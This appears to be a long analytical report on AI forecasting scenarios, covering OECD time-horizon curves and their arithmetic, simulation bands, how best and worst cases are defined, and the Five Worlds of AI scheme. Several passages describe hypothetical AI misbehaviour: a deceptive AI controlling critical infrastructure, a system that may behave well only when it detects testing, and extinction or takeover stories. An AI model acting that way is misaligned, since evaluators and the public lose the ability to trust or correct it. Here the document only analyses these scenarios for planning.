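| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They are easier to use but still lose coherence on long tasks and need detailed prompting. The team compares this with passenger aircraft, whose speed increased greatly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises sharply above that speed.

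In the Progress Slows scenario, AI systems handle well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, and people check the important decisions. The slowdown resembles the one in antibiotic discovery, where researchers found many new drugs from the 1940s to the 1960s, then used up what their methods could easily find.

In the Progress Continues scenario, AI systems complete many month-long digital projects with only general direction from people. They learn on the job to some extent, through large working memories and frequent retraining. Robots do some tasks outside factories and warehouses. The historical parallel is Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades.

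In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI systems match or surpass people at most or all cognitive work, but robots still lag in most roles they weren't built for. For this scenario, the team cites DNA sequencing, whose cost efficiency improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020.

The scores are hypothetical, and whole levels are too coarse to show some of the differences between the scenarios. For example, five of the nine scores in Progress Slows are the same as in Progress Stalls, although the team expects small gains in all five.

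The scores can show uneven progress across abilities, which a single curve can't. Each scenario has two variants in which some abilities advance faster or slower than the rest. In Forgetful AI, a variant of Progress Continues, memory stays at 3, which also lowers social interaction to 2 and problem solving to 3. In Digital-Only AI, another variant, vision stays at 3 and both physical scores stay at 2. A curve for software tasks could look the same in Digital-Only AI as in the main scenario, although only the main scenario has useful robots.

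### The rules for the curves

The curves come from an annex to the OECD paper, and the team used them as one input among several, alongside interviews and a review of research. For each kind of task, the team took the current horizon and its recent doubling time, which was about seven months for software. It then applied four rules:

- **Stalls:** the horizon doubles once more and stays there.
- **Slows:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
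- **Continues:** every doubling takes seven months.
- **Accelerates:** each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Apart from Stalls, the rules differ in only one number. Call it q, the length of each doubling divided by the length of the previous one. It is 1.3 in Slows, 1 in Continues and 0.9 in Accelerates. If the first doubling takes seven months, the time needed for n doublings is

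T(n) = 7 + 7q + 7q² + … + 7qⁿ⁻¹ = 7(qⁿ − 1)/(q − 1) months,

or simply 7n when q is 1. Solving for n gives the number of doublings after t months:

n(t) = ln(1 + (q − 1)t/7) / ln q.

The horizon is then the starting value times 2ⁿ. The table below starts from GPT-5's 26-minute horizon at 80% success in August 2025. Its numbers are calculated from the rules, and the OECD team did not publish them.

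| Months after August 2025 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 min | 26 min | 26 min | 26 min |
| 9 | 52 min | 62 min | 63 min | 64 min |
| 24 | 52 min | 2.8 hours | 4.7 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 36 | 52 min | 5.1 hours | 15 hours | 50 hours |
| 48 | 52 min | 8.3 hours | 50 hours | Over one month |
| 60 | 52 min | 12.5 hours | 165 hours | Over one month |

In the Slows column, the five doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8, 15.4 and 20 months. Together they take just over 63 months and would bring the horizon to 13.9 hours, so the figure of about 12 hours after 60 months is right. In the Continues column, eight doublings take 56 months and bring the horizon to 111 hours, and another four months of growth bring it to 165 hours.

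On the Accelerates path, the time horizon passes one month in July 2029, after about 47 months. The OECD team ends all its curves at one month because it assumes that the time horizon is no longer a useful indicator for longer tasks. It counts a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is every hour of a calendar month. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. By that standard, Accelerates reaches one month in early 2029, Continues in August 2030, and Slows in 2042.

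The same problem affects the OECD's published estimates. For software at 50% success, the paper lists 24 days for mid-2030 in Progress Continues. Eight doublings of 137 minutes equal 24 days only if each day contains 24 hours of work. The total is about 585 hours, or three and a half months in a normal job, while the scenario's description refers to tasks that take a person roughly a month. Reading the figure as 24 eight-hour days would underestimate it by a factor of three.

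Without the cap, the formula for Accelerates would give an infinitely long task in June 2031, because each doubling is shorter than the last and even an endless series of them takes only 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months. At 60 months it would give about 157,000 hours, nearly 80 years of full-time work. The OECD team doesn't claim this will happen. A constant percentage speed-up can describe a few years of acceleration, but it can't go on for long, and the team expects electricity supply to start limiting the growth of training runs around 2030.

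### How much do the dates depend on the assumptions?

The OECD team calls the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and gives alternatives. If each doubling came 30% faster, the fast scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no speed-up in 2037. Lowering the assumed speed-up from 30% to 3% therefore delays the scenario by seven years.

These dates don't all fit the one-month cap. The horizon starts at 26 minutes and needs about 10.7 doublings to reach the cap. With a 30% speed-up that takes until mid-2027, which matches the published date, but it takes until January 2031 with 3% and November 2031 with none. The published dates do fit if the scenario arrives after about 20 doublings, which would also put the 10% version in autumn 2030. By then the horizon would be over 450,000 hours, more than 200 years of full-time work. The team doesn't state such a threshold, so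 this is an inference from its dates. If it is right, the sensitivity test applies to a point far beyond the range in which the team trusts the measure, and it exaggerates the effect on nearer milestones, since going from 10% to 3% delays the one-month cap by only about a year and a half.

The evidence gives little help in choosing a percentage for the speed-up, which is supposed to come from continued scaling, new algorithms and AI systems that help to write code. The OECD team cites randomised trials on the last of these. In one set of trials, developers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. In another, experienced developers became about 20% slower, although they believed the tools had helped. One could use these results to argue for a speed-up or for none, but they give no reason to choose 10% in particular.

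The other inputs also change the dates. Using the 50% horizon instead of the 80% one brings every milestone in Continues forward by about 17 months. The doubling time depends on the years and tasks used to estimate it. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. If Continues used 89 days, it would reach a working month in autumn 2027 instead of August 2030. The METR researcher still trusts the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, more than any single model's horizon. Even so, "progress continues as before" can refer to either the long-run trend or the faster one since 2024.

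The extrapolations for other kinds of task are even less certain. The OECD team applied its rules to seven kinds, with doubling times from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for driving. The time horizon for computer use starts at 1.8 minutes and doubles every four months. By mid-2030 it reaches three hours in Slows and more than a month in Continues, and this difference comes from one assumed percentage. The starting points are also partly assumed. When a benchmark publishes only an overall score, METR can't estimate β from it and uses the value from its software tasks instead.

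### When could measurements tell the curves apart?

All four curves reach 52 minutes after seven months, because the rules only start to differ after the first doubling. After nine months the highest is 64 minutes and the lowest is still 52, a difference of 24%.

METR's measurements aren't nearly precise enough to detect that. Their error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and they get wider for the best systems because few of the tasks are hard enough. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Changing the tasks can also have a large effect. The January 2026 revision raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the model hadn't changed.

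Suppose a single measurement can separate two curves only if they differ by at least a factor of two. Continues reaches twice the height of Stalls after 14 months, in October 2026. It reaches twice the height of Slows after about 28 months, and Accelerates reaches twice the height of Continues after about 30. A government that wanted to know whether progress was slowing or continuing as before would therefore have to wait until around the end of 2027.

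Several measurements together would distinguish the curves better than one, and comparisons between models are a little more precise than single values because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In Slows, Continues and Accelerates, the 50% horizon passes 16 hours within about 25 months, before any of these curves differs from its neighbour by a factor of two. Researchers will therefore need longer tasks to tell which curve is closest to actual progress.

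### Bands from simulations

The OECD team didn't assign probabilities to its curves, but other researchers use simulations to estimate how likely different futures are. They write equations that link inputs such as computing power to AI progress, and assign probabilities to the possible values of each uncertain input. A computer then draws a value for every input, calculates when AI reaches some milestone, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 80% of the resulting dates form an 80% band.

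Suppose an analyst uses the OECD's formula to estimate when AI will reach a horizon of 167 hours at 80% success. The analyst doesn't know whether doublings will get shorter or longer, and treats every change between 10% shorter and 10% longer as equally likely. The middle date is August 2030, and the 80% band runs from spring 2029 to June 2032. If a colleague allows changes of up to 30% either way, the middle date stays the same, but the band runs from October 2027 to August 2038. The 10% and 30% limits are invented for illustration, but changing from one to the other widens the band from about three years to nearly eleven without any new evidence.

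An 80% band contains the milestone dates from 80% of the model's runs, given the equations and input ranges that the modelers chose. It represents an 80% chance in the real world only if those choices are right. The width of a hurricane forecast cone, by contrast, is based on the errors of past forecasts.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a recent simulation of this kind. It has eight parameters and estimates when AI will do 99% of AI research and development. METR's researcher built it as an alternative to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. That model has 33 parameters and estimates dates for several milestones, including the full automation of coding. More parameters let a modeller include more factors that might matter, but they also make a model harder to understand and easier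 to fit too closely to past data, and the results can depend heavily on a few assumptions.

One of the 33 parameters, much like q in the OECD's rules, sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder than the last. According to METR, changing this parameter alone could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. There is a reasonable argument that doublings should get easier, since an AI system that could do everything a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon. But a modeller can't work out from that argument how much easier each doubling should be, and METR's researcher thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the question. He suspects that more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up researchers' work, would narrow the range. But those measures also have problems, as the conflicting results from trials of coding assistants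 suggest.

A simulated band also leaves out anything the modeller left out of the equations. If a model doesn't include the possibility of a war over Taiwan, such a war won't interrupt the chip supply in any of 10,000 runs, and the band will be too narrow. The band also doesn't reflect mistakes in the model's design, because every run shares them. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its predicted date for full coding automation became about three to five years later. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up research before that point. Some forecasters try to account for omissions and design mistakes by publishing a hand-adjusted date alongside the model's.

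Each edge of a band usually combines points from different runs, so it isn't a scenario that any one run followed. When researchers plot a band for a quantity over time, they sort the runs again at each date, and a run near the bottom in 2027 may be near the top in 2030. The OECD team mentions the opposite kind of path, in which AI advances quickly until 2027 and then levels off. A simulation could contain many such runs without the band showing it. The OECD's own curves also leave out this path, because each one follows the same rule until 2030.

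In their report for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts to check its methods against, and that nobody has independently validated the most influential models. The report, which language models drafted and people checked, recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. A government using the wider of the two invented bands above would prepare for the possibility that AI systems can do a month's work in 2027, and for the possibility that they still can't in 2038.

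## How are the best and worst endpoints defined?

An early date for automated AI research is neither good nor bad in itself, so the edges of a simulated band are not yet a best and a worst case. Someone still has to decide what counts as better, and people use the two phrases in at least four ways. Suppose a minister asks for the worst case for AI and unemployment in 2030. With invented figures, the answer could be any of these:

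- AI systems become as capable as anyone thinks plausible. This is the extreme of a driver.
- Nobody has a job. This is the extreme of an outcome.
- Unemployment passes 14%, as it does in only 5% of a model's runs. This is a percentile.
- Unemployment reaches 11%, the worst level that officials have agreed to prepare for. This is a planning standard.

"Best case" is ambiguous in the same way, except that governments rarely set a standard for how much good news to prepare for.

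GO-Science mostly uses the extremes of its drivers, but its scores of 1 and 5 are not absolute limits. A 1 for capability still means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. A 1 for adoption still means widespread use, and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use, because nobody could prevent all of it. The OECD's slowest scenario is slower, since its best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Officials who test a plan against "the slow case" are therefore testing it against different assumptions depending on which set of scenarios they use.

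### The reasonable worst case

The UK government's public *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, and officials describe each risk by its "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The wording has changed little since 2015, when the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* referred to a "challenging manifestation" of an event. Under internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, this manifestation should be "challenging yet plausible".

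Officials first decide how bad the event is, then estimate the chance of one that bad. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill, and put the chance of this at 5 to 25% over five years. If the chance is the same every year, that is 10 to 44% over a decade. A reasonable worst case can therefore be fairly likely, though the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) points out that it isn't a prediction of what is most likely to happen. For malicious risks such as cyberattacks, officials look only two years ahead because those threats change faster.

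Applying the standard to AI means deciding which extremes are too unlikely to plan for, with no record of past cases to help. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%. The lowest likelihood band in the British register is below 0.2%, so 5% would not look negligible. But the survey question had no five-year limit, and the answers are opinions about something that has never happened. They establish that extinction would be hard to leave out of a reasonable worst case for the next five years without an argument, but not that it belongs there.

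The UK government mostly avoids this problem by treating AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life over many years. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method and considers how AI could make acute events, such as cyberattacks, worse. The chronic category fits some AI dangers better than others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as two different risks. A gradual loss looks like a chronic risk, but a sudden one would be an emergency like a national power cut, and planners would want to know in advance how bad it could get.

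### A worst case as a percentile

Nobody seems to have published a set of AI scenarios that defines its worst case by a percentile, but one expert study comes close. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports that MIT researchers consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* shows the average answers.

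*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as they were. A planner who defined the worst case as the worst tenth of outcomes would therefore have to prepare for a catastrophe from each of those 18 risks.

This is less precise than it sounds. The study's examples of catastrophic harm include more than a million deaths and a loss of more than $100 billion, which are very different events. A few experts with very high estimates can also raise an average. A percentile is only as reliable as the probabilities behind it, which here are judgements by people who have never seen most of the events in question.

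### Fast progress is not the same as a good outcome

Speed alone doesn't determine whether a scenario is the best or worst case, though people often call the fastest path one or the other. In the British scenarios of 2026, ordered from the least capable AI (Slow Burn) to the most capable (Take-Off), the security scores are 4, 2, 5, 4 and 1. The scenario with the most capable AI has the weakest security, but the one with the strongest security is in the middle of the capability range.

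Take-Off has the fastest economic growth of the five scenarios, at the level of the post-war boom, and compresses decades of scientific discovery into years. It would be the best case if growth were the only measure, but it is the worst for security because a deceptive AI system controls critical infrastructure. Slow Burn has little disruption and little gain, so it would seem better to someone who feared losing control than to someone who hoped for cures and higher wages.

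One of the British scenarios from 2023 could be both the best and the worst case. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a company releases a system that can do almost any task and passes the agreed safety checks. Prosperity is rising, and some employers have shortened the working week. But evaluators can't tell whether the system behaves well only because it detects that they are testing it. GO-Science thought this scenario had the greatest potential for both benefit and catastrophe. Some experts it consulted found such an outcome implausible by 2030.

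#### Five Worlds of AI

Two computer scientists, Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), separate the size of the change from its value. They reach their five endpoints through a short series of questions:

1. Does AI run out of steam fairly soon? If so, the world is AI-Fizzle.
2. If not, does civilisation continue in a form that we would recognise?
3. Is the result good or bad for people? If civilisation continues, the good version is Futurama and the bad one is AI-Dystopia. If it doesn't, the good version is Singularia and the bad one is Paperclipalypse.

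In the AI-Fizzle scenario, AI follows a path like that of nuclear power, which began with great hopes but left much of its potential unused. AI still replaces some jobs and raises productivity, but it isn't the defining technology of the century. In the Futurama scenario, AI brings a change as large as the industrial revolution. AI systems do many expert tasks cheaply, people still use them as tools, and the benefits reach the poor as well as the rich.

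AI-Dystopia starts from similar technology. Governments and companies use it for surveillance, a tiny elite gets rich while many people lose their jobs, and rulers no longer depend on human subordinates who might refuse an order.

In both Singularia, the best case, and Paperclipalypse, the worst, AI systems improve themselves and no longer need people for data or hardware. In Singularia, they are benevolent and give everyone material abundance. In Paperclipalypse, they are hostile or indifferent, and humanity dies out. The name Paperclipalypse comes from a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

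Aaronson and Barak admit that people could disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, much as they disagree about today's economy. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments which world would have people turning into cyborgs, Aaronson answered that it depends on whether you think life as a cyborg is heaven, hell or neither. How capable AI becomes is mostly a factual question, but better forecasting wouldn't settle whether the resulting world is good or bad.

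The scheme has no place for a large but mixed change. Another commenter, quoted in *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, objected that Aaronson and Barak had sorted futures by outcome and then picked examples far apart, which makes the groups look more distinct than they are. The criticism is especially fair for Futurama and AI-Dystopia, because a society could easily have both better medicine and much more surveillance. Forecasters don't seem able to separate the two by likelihood either. In Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 245 forecasters gave Futurama about 30% and AI-Dystopia about 26%.

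### The bad endpoints

Writers on AI describe at least six kinds of bad ending, which differ in what people lose and whether anyone could put things right afterwards. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Endpoint | What happens | Example | Could people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | AI delivers far less than people hoped | AI-Fizzle | Yes, if research picks up again |
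| Mass unemployment | Firms replace workers faster than new jobs appear | Transformation Economy | Partly, through new work and redistribution |
| Concentrated power | A few companies or one state control the leading systems | AI-Dystopia | With difficulty, since those in control can resist |
| Gradual loss of human influence | People approve decisions that they no longer understand | Take-Off | Less easily every year |
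| Extinction | Everyone dies | Paperclipalypse | No |
| Vast suffering | Far more beings suffer than ever before | None in the British set | Possibly never |

Stagnation is the mildest worst case because people miss out on benefits rather than lose what they already have, but it can still do harm. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank describes a "damp squib", in which the AI bubble bursts or deflates and productivity barely changes. Slow Burn includes a market correction of this kind, and many start-ups collapse. GO-Science adds that a slow decade could leave institutions unprepared if researchers then found a better design.

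Mass unemployment and concentrated power often appear together, but neither requires the other. Transformation Economy has both, but a government could use AI to control its citizens while keeping them all in work.

If human influence fades, eventually nobody decides what happens, whereas some people still do when power is concentrated. In Transformation Economy, managers keep the final say over strategy but overrule their AI systems less and less often. By 2030 in Take-Off, managers approve almost everything, including advice they struggle to understand. People may not notice that they are losing control until it is hard to reverse, because it doesn't happen on a single day.

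Aaronson and Barak describe the usual extinction story as much more abrupt. An AI system with a strange but powerful goal works out that people are in the way and kills them before anyone has seen a smaller disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an advocate of stopping AI development, objected in the comments that the goal need not be strange or simple. An AI system could have thousands of desires, and people would still die if satisfying them used up all available resources and none of them involved keeping people alive. Barak replied that the future is uncertain even for very intelligent systems, so they would have reason to conserve other species instead of using up everything. Evidence from present systems can't settle their disagreement about what such systems would want.

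Futures with suffering on a vast scale, which some researchers call s-risks, get much less attention. They could come about if people or AI systems created enormous numbers of digital minds that can suffer and treated them badly, or if powerful AI systems in conflict carried out cruel threats. Some people consider such a future, rather than extinction, the worst endpoint, because extinction would at least end suffering. Others doubt that software can suffer at all, or give more weight to the happiness that extinction would prevent.

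### The good endpoints

In the most modest good ending, AI is a tool under human direction. People in Futurama feel no more inferior to AI than to a car that moves faster than they can run. AI systems there sometimes cause harm, mostly because people are careless or malicious. The nearest British equivalent is Augmented Growth, the most favourable of the five British scenarios, but many workers in it lose skills and struggle when the AI systems fail.

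A more ambitious best case is shared abundance. In Aaronson and Barak's Singularia, AI systems that are simply assumed to be generous solve people's material problems, and people have presumably stopped running things. In its Take-Off scenario, however, GO-Science expects the abundance of the 2030s to go overwhelmingly to those who own computing infrastructure, energy and capital, unless someone intervenes. A writer who calls abundance a best case should therefore explain how people would share it.

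Existential hope is the counterpart of existential risk. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced the term in 2015 for the chance of something extremely good happening, such as an event that makes the long-term future look far better. A reliable method for keeping very capable AI systems safe might qualify. Such an event could happen in a year when wages, jobs and growth didn't change, so scenarios that describe living standards in 2030 could miss it.

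### The Dallas Fed's chart

One widely shared chart uses income per head to compare good and bad outcomes. It comes from *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (June 2025), by Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The chart shows American GDP per head from 1870 to 2024 and extends it to 2050 along four paths. Over the historical period, GDP per head grew by about 1.9% a year, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of computers.

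On one path, this trend continues. On another, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which Wynne and Derr consider more reasonable than the extremes. The other two paths follow a technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes very rapid. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the other version, machines turn against people and humanity dies out.

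| Path to 2050 | Growth in income per head | Level in 2050 (2024 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 1.9% a year | 163 |
| Modest boost from AI | 2.2% for ten years, then 1.9% | 168 |
| Benign singularity | Faster and faster | No figure |
| Extinction | Collapse | 0 |

The levels of 163 and 168 are calculated from the growth rates. Moneywise puts the difference between these two paths at roughly $2,900 per American a year by 2050. Thornhill's *Who's right about AI* gives the boosted growth rate as 2.1%, which would lower the higher level from 168 to 166.

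The 0.3-point boost is the bottom of a range estimated by economists at Goldman Sachs, which runs to 3.0 points with a median of 1.5. By the same arithmetic, the median would bring the 2050 level to 189 and the top of the range would bring it to 218, compared with 168 for a 0.3-point boost. The chart shows neither of these higher levels, only a small improvement, infinite wealth and the end of humanity, although the difference between 168 and 218 would matter a great deal to a pension fund or a finance ministry.

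Richey complains in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that no model or regression lies behind the two singularity lines. He is right, but Wynne and Derr call the lines hypothetical and say there is little evidence for giving either much weight. The lines are harmless as illustrations of what people are arguing about.

The vertical axis is a bigger problem. GDP per head is an average, so it can rise while most people get poorer. This could happen in Take-Off, where the economy booms but unemployment is above recession levels. GDP per head also doesn't measure surveillance or the loss of human influence, and it is undefined after extinction because there is no population to divide by. Using income to measure how good a future is therefore excludes several of the bad endpoints.

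### The date, the beneficiaries and the policy response

Whether a scenario seems good or bad can depend on when it ends. GO-Science ends its scenarios in 2030 but adds a short outlook to 2040 for each. In the outlook for Augmented Growth, the economy could grow by as much as a third during the 2030s, but the customs and laws that kept people involved in most decisions might stop protecting their jobs, and dangerous systems might spread. Extinction appears only in the outlook for Take-Off, as the most extreme possibility after 2030, so someone who read only the 2030 endpoints could wrongly conclude that GO-Science had ruled it out.

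Which future is best or worst also depends on whose interests count. Transformation Economy is bad for Britain partly because so much of the profit goes abroad, but a shareholder in one of the two leading American companies might be delighted with it. GO-Science advises officials to ask which scenario is best for the UK or for their own objective, and whether people in other countries would prefer a different one. The ranking could even depend on species. One commenter on *Five Worlds of AI* thought a future without people, which most people would probably call a catastrophe, could count as Singularia if some beings in it led joyful lives.

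The third choice is whether anyone in the scenario tries to prevent the bad ending. The British scenarios describe what could happen if the UK government took no further action, which the office itself called implausible in 2023. Other governments do act. In Augmented Growth, the best scenario, allies including the Five Eyes countries agree on safety standards. Britain is one of the five, so the scenario seems to include some British policy despite that assumption.

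The MIT experts answered their questions twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual and once assuming that they took pragmatic steps to reduce the risks. They expected these steps to make the harm less severe, so a worst case that assumes no response may exaggerate the danger. But even with these steps, they put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

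Aaronson and Barak think ordinary regulation matters most in determining whether the outcome is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. It would be unnecessary in Singularia, and in Paperclipalypse it could at best delay the end by a few years. They conclude that there may be reasons to concentrate on the other worlds, however likely Paperclipalypse is. This follows only if people can do nothing else about Paperclipalypse, and Aaronson and Barak mention one exception, a worldwide agreement to shut down AI development, enforced by military power.

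### Whose best case?

If every endpoint involves a choice of date, beneficiary and measure, the people who make these choices have a lot of influence. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) that popular visions of AI carry their authors' values into policy and make other options harder to see. They draw on the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of the future that technology should bring about. Avin makes the related point that ideas about the more distant future of AI draw on stories older than the technology.

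Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone and wants an international "off switch" for its development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to produce abundance, and regards regulation as the threat. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants technology to serve marginalised communities and believes they should be free to refuse it. MIRI would consider a worldwide halt to advanced AI close to the best available outcome, while Andreessen would consider it close to the worst. DAIR's preferred future is hard to place on a scale of capability, since it may involve choosing not to build something.

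They also find that each of the three texts treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They call this determinism, which seems too strong, because "this will happen unless we act" is a conditional claim, and most public health warnings have the same form. A claim also doesn't become false because the person making it has strong values, so MIRI could be right or wrong about extinction whatever one thinks of its politics.

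Because the comparison uses only one text for each camp, it can illustrate the problem but not measure how common it is. Oldenburg and Papyshev see traces of the same thinking in laws, such as a 2023 American order that tied oversight to the amount of computing power used in training, but they acknowledge that they haven't traced how such ideas reach policymakers. They recommend instead judging AI by its observable effects and adapting the rules as evidence comes in. This approach is sensible for bias or job losses, where governments can correct their mistakes, but it offers little help with human extinction, because nobody would be left to observe the effects.

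One way to answer the objection about values is to involve more people. GO-Science commissioned the research company Thinks to discuss its 2023 scenarios with members of the public. Participants put safety above capability. They thought government and regulators were responsible for the safe use of AI and for protecting jobs. They also found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities.

That last result is hard to interpret because GO-Science had deliberately left out largely favourable scenarios. People who had just read about five troubled futures might well find such futures easier to picture. They were also responding to endpoints that experts had already chosen. The office said it had run the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked, and that much larger public discussions were needed.

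Other researchers bring the public in earlier. In *Particip-AI* (2024), ordinary users think up uses for AI at roughly today's level of ability and at a higher one. They then consider the harms and benefits of developing each use, and of not developing it. Asking about both is a useful check on scenario sets that include only the dangers of development. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), researchers asked people to write a scenario of at least 1,000 characters about a personal chatbot, then name the values behind it. The researchers blocked copying and pasting, partly to stop participants from using ChatGPT to write the scenario.

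Some projects start with groups that technology companies rarely consult. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviews 59 works, 20 of which used workshops to produce their scenarios. In one, researchers helped two indigenous communities in Namibia and Angola imagine technologies of their own. In another, young Black adults designed futures they wanted to live in.

Exercises like these can reveal preferences that a panel of AI experts would miss, and they make it harder to present one group's best case as everybody's. They don't produce a neutral endpoint, because participants have their own values and the organisers choose whom to invite. They are also less useful for factual disputes, such as whether people could keep control of the systems in Take-Off, because the public has no more evidence about these than the experts do.

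## Is the middle path the likeliest, and should paths carry probabilities?

A set of scenarios usually includes a moderate path between the best and the worst, and readers tend to treat it as the forecast. Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1980s, advised against sets of three scenarios for this reason. He warned that people new to the method pick the middle one as the most likely and then plan for it alone. But a path is intermediate only because its endpoint lies between the others. Its writers may have continued a trend, averaged the extremes, or mixed good features with bad ones, and none of these methods makes the path probable.

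### What puts a path in the middle?

In the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, the time horizon for software tasks keeps doubling every seven months until 2030. To sustain that rate, companies must keep multiplying the computing power behind their systems even as electricity becomes scarcer, while AI systems that help with research speed progress up. The rate stays constant only if these pressures roughly cancel out, so the assumption is less neutral than it looks. Writers also have to choose which trend to continue, and METR's long-run and recent trends differ by almost three years on when AI will be able to do month-long tasks.

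One measurement is already well above the seven-month path. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results in May 2026, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The OECD's rules give 63 minutes for that month if progress continues and 64 if it accelerates. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and its error bars are wide, so much of the gap may not be real. Still, the measurement gives no reason to think the seven-month path is more likely than a faster one.

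An average of the extremes can be an outcome that is itself impossible. As an invented example, suppose there is an even chance that AI systems take over most AI research before 2030. If they do, the time horizon reaches 1,000 hours, and if they don't, it reaches 10. The average is 505 hours and the halfway point on a logarithmic scale is 100, but neither can happen. The average also moves whenever someone picks a more dramatic worst case, even though nothing in the world has changed.

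Averaging people's opinions can do the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. On the pace of progress, one expert wrote of a wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly, while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged", so a path halfway between them would represent neither view.

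The remaining paths mix good and bad features, such as the British scenario Augmented Growth, in which wages rise but many workers lose skills. Some mixture seems likely. If a scenario has six features and each can turn out well or badly, 62 of the 64 possible combinations are mixed. If each feature has even odds and there are no links between them, the chance of some mixture is about 97%. But any particular mixture has a one in 64 chance, the same as the all-good outcome or the all-bad one. Links between features make the all-good and all-bad outcomes more likely. The experts behind the 2023 British scenarios thought high capability tended to go with weak safety and poor cooperation, so several things could well go wrong together.

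### How a high path became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have had a long argument about a path whose label made it sound more likely than it was. For the United Nations climate assessment of 2013 and 2014, modellers used four paths for greenhouse gases, named after the extra heating they would cause in 2100. The highest was RCP8.5, at 8.5 watts per square metre. The team that built it called it a baseline because it included no specific target for limiting climate change. The team also assumed a large population, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal, which put the path near the top of the range of such baselines.

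Many scientists and journalists later described RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that the path needed about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and led to nearly 5°C of warming, compared with about 3°C under policies already in place. They wanted researchers to label it an unlikely worst case. The mistake is understandable, because readers took "baseline" to mean where the world was heading, when modellers meant only that they had left out climate policy.

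Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later in 2020, replying that its total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real total and that it remained the best match up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on emissions from land use, and that the path's future fossil-fuel emissions were well above current projections. They seem right about the later decades. The close match up to 2020 was weak evidence for RCP8.5 because the four paths hardly differed by then, much as the OECD's curves hardly differ in their first nine months.

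Other arguments for keeping a very high path hold even if it is unlikely. Thawing soils could release more carbon than expected, and engineers designing a sea wall want to know what it would have to withstand.

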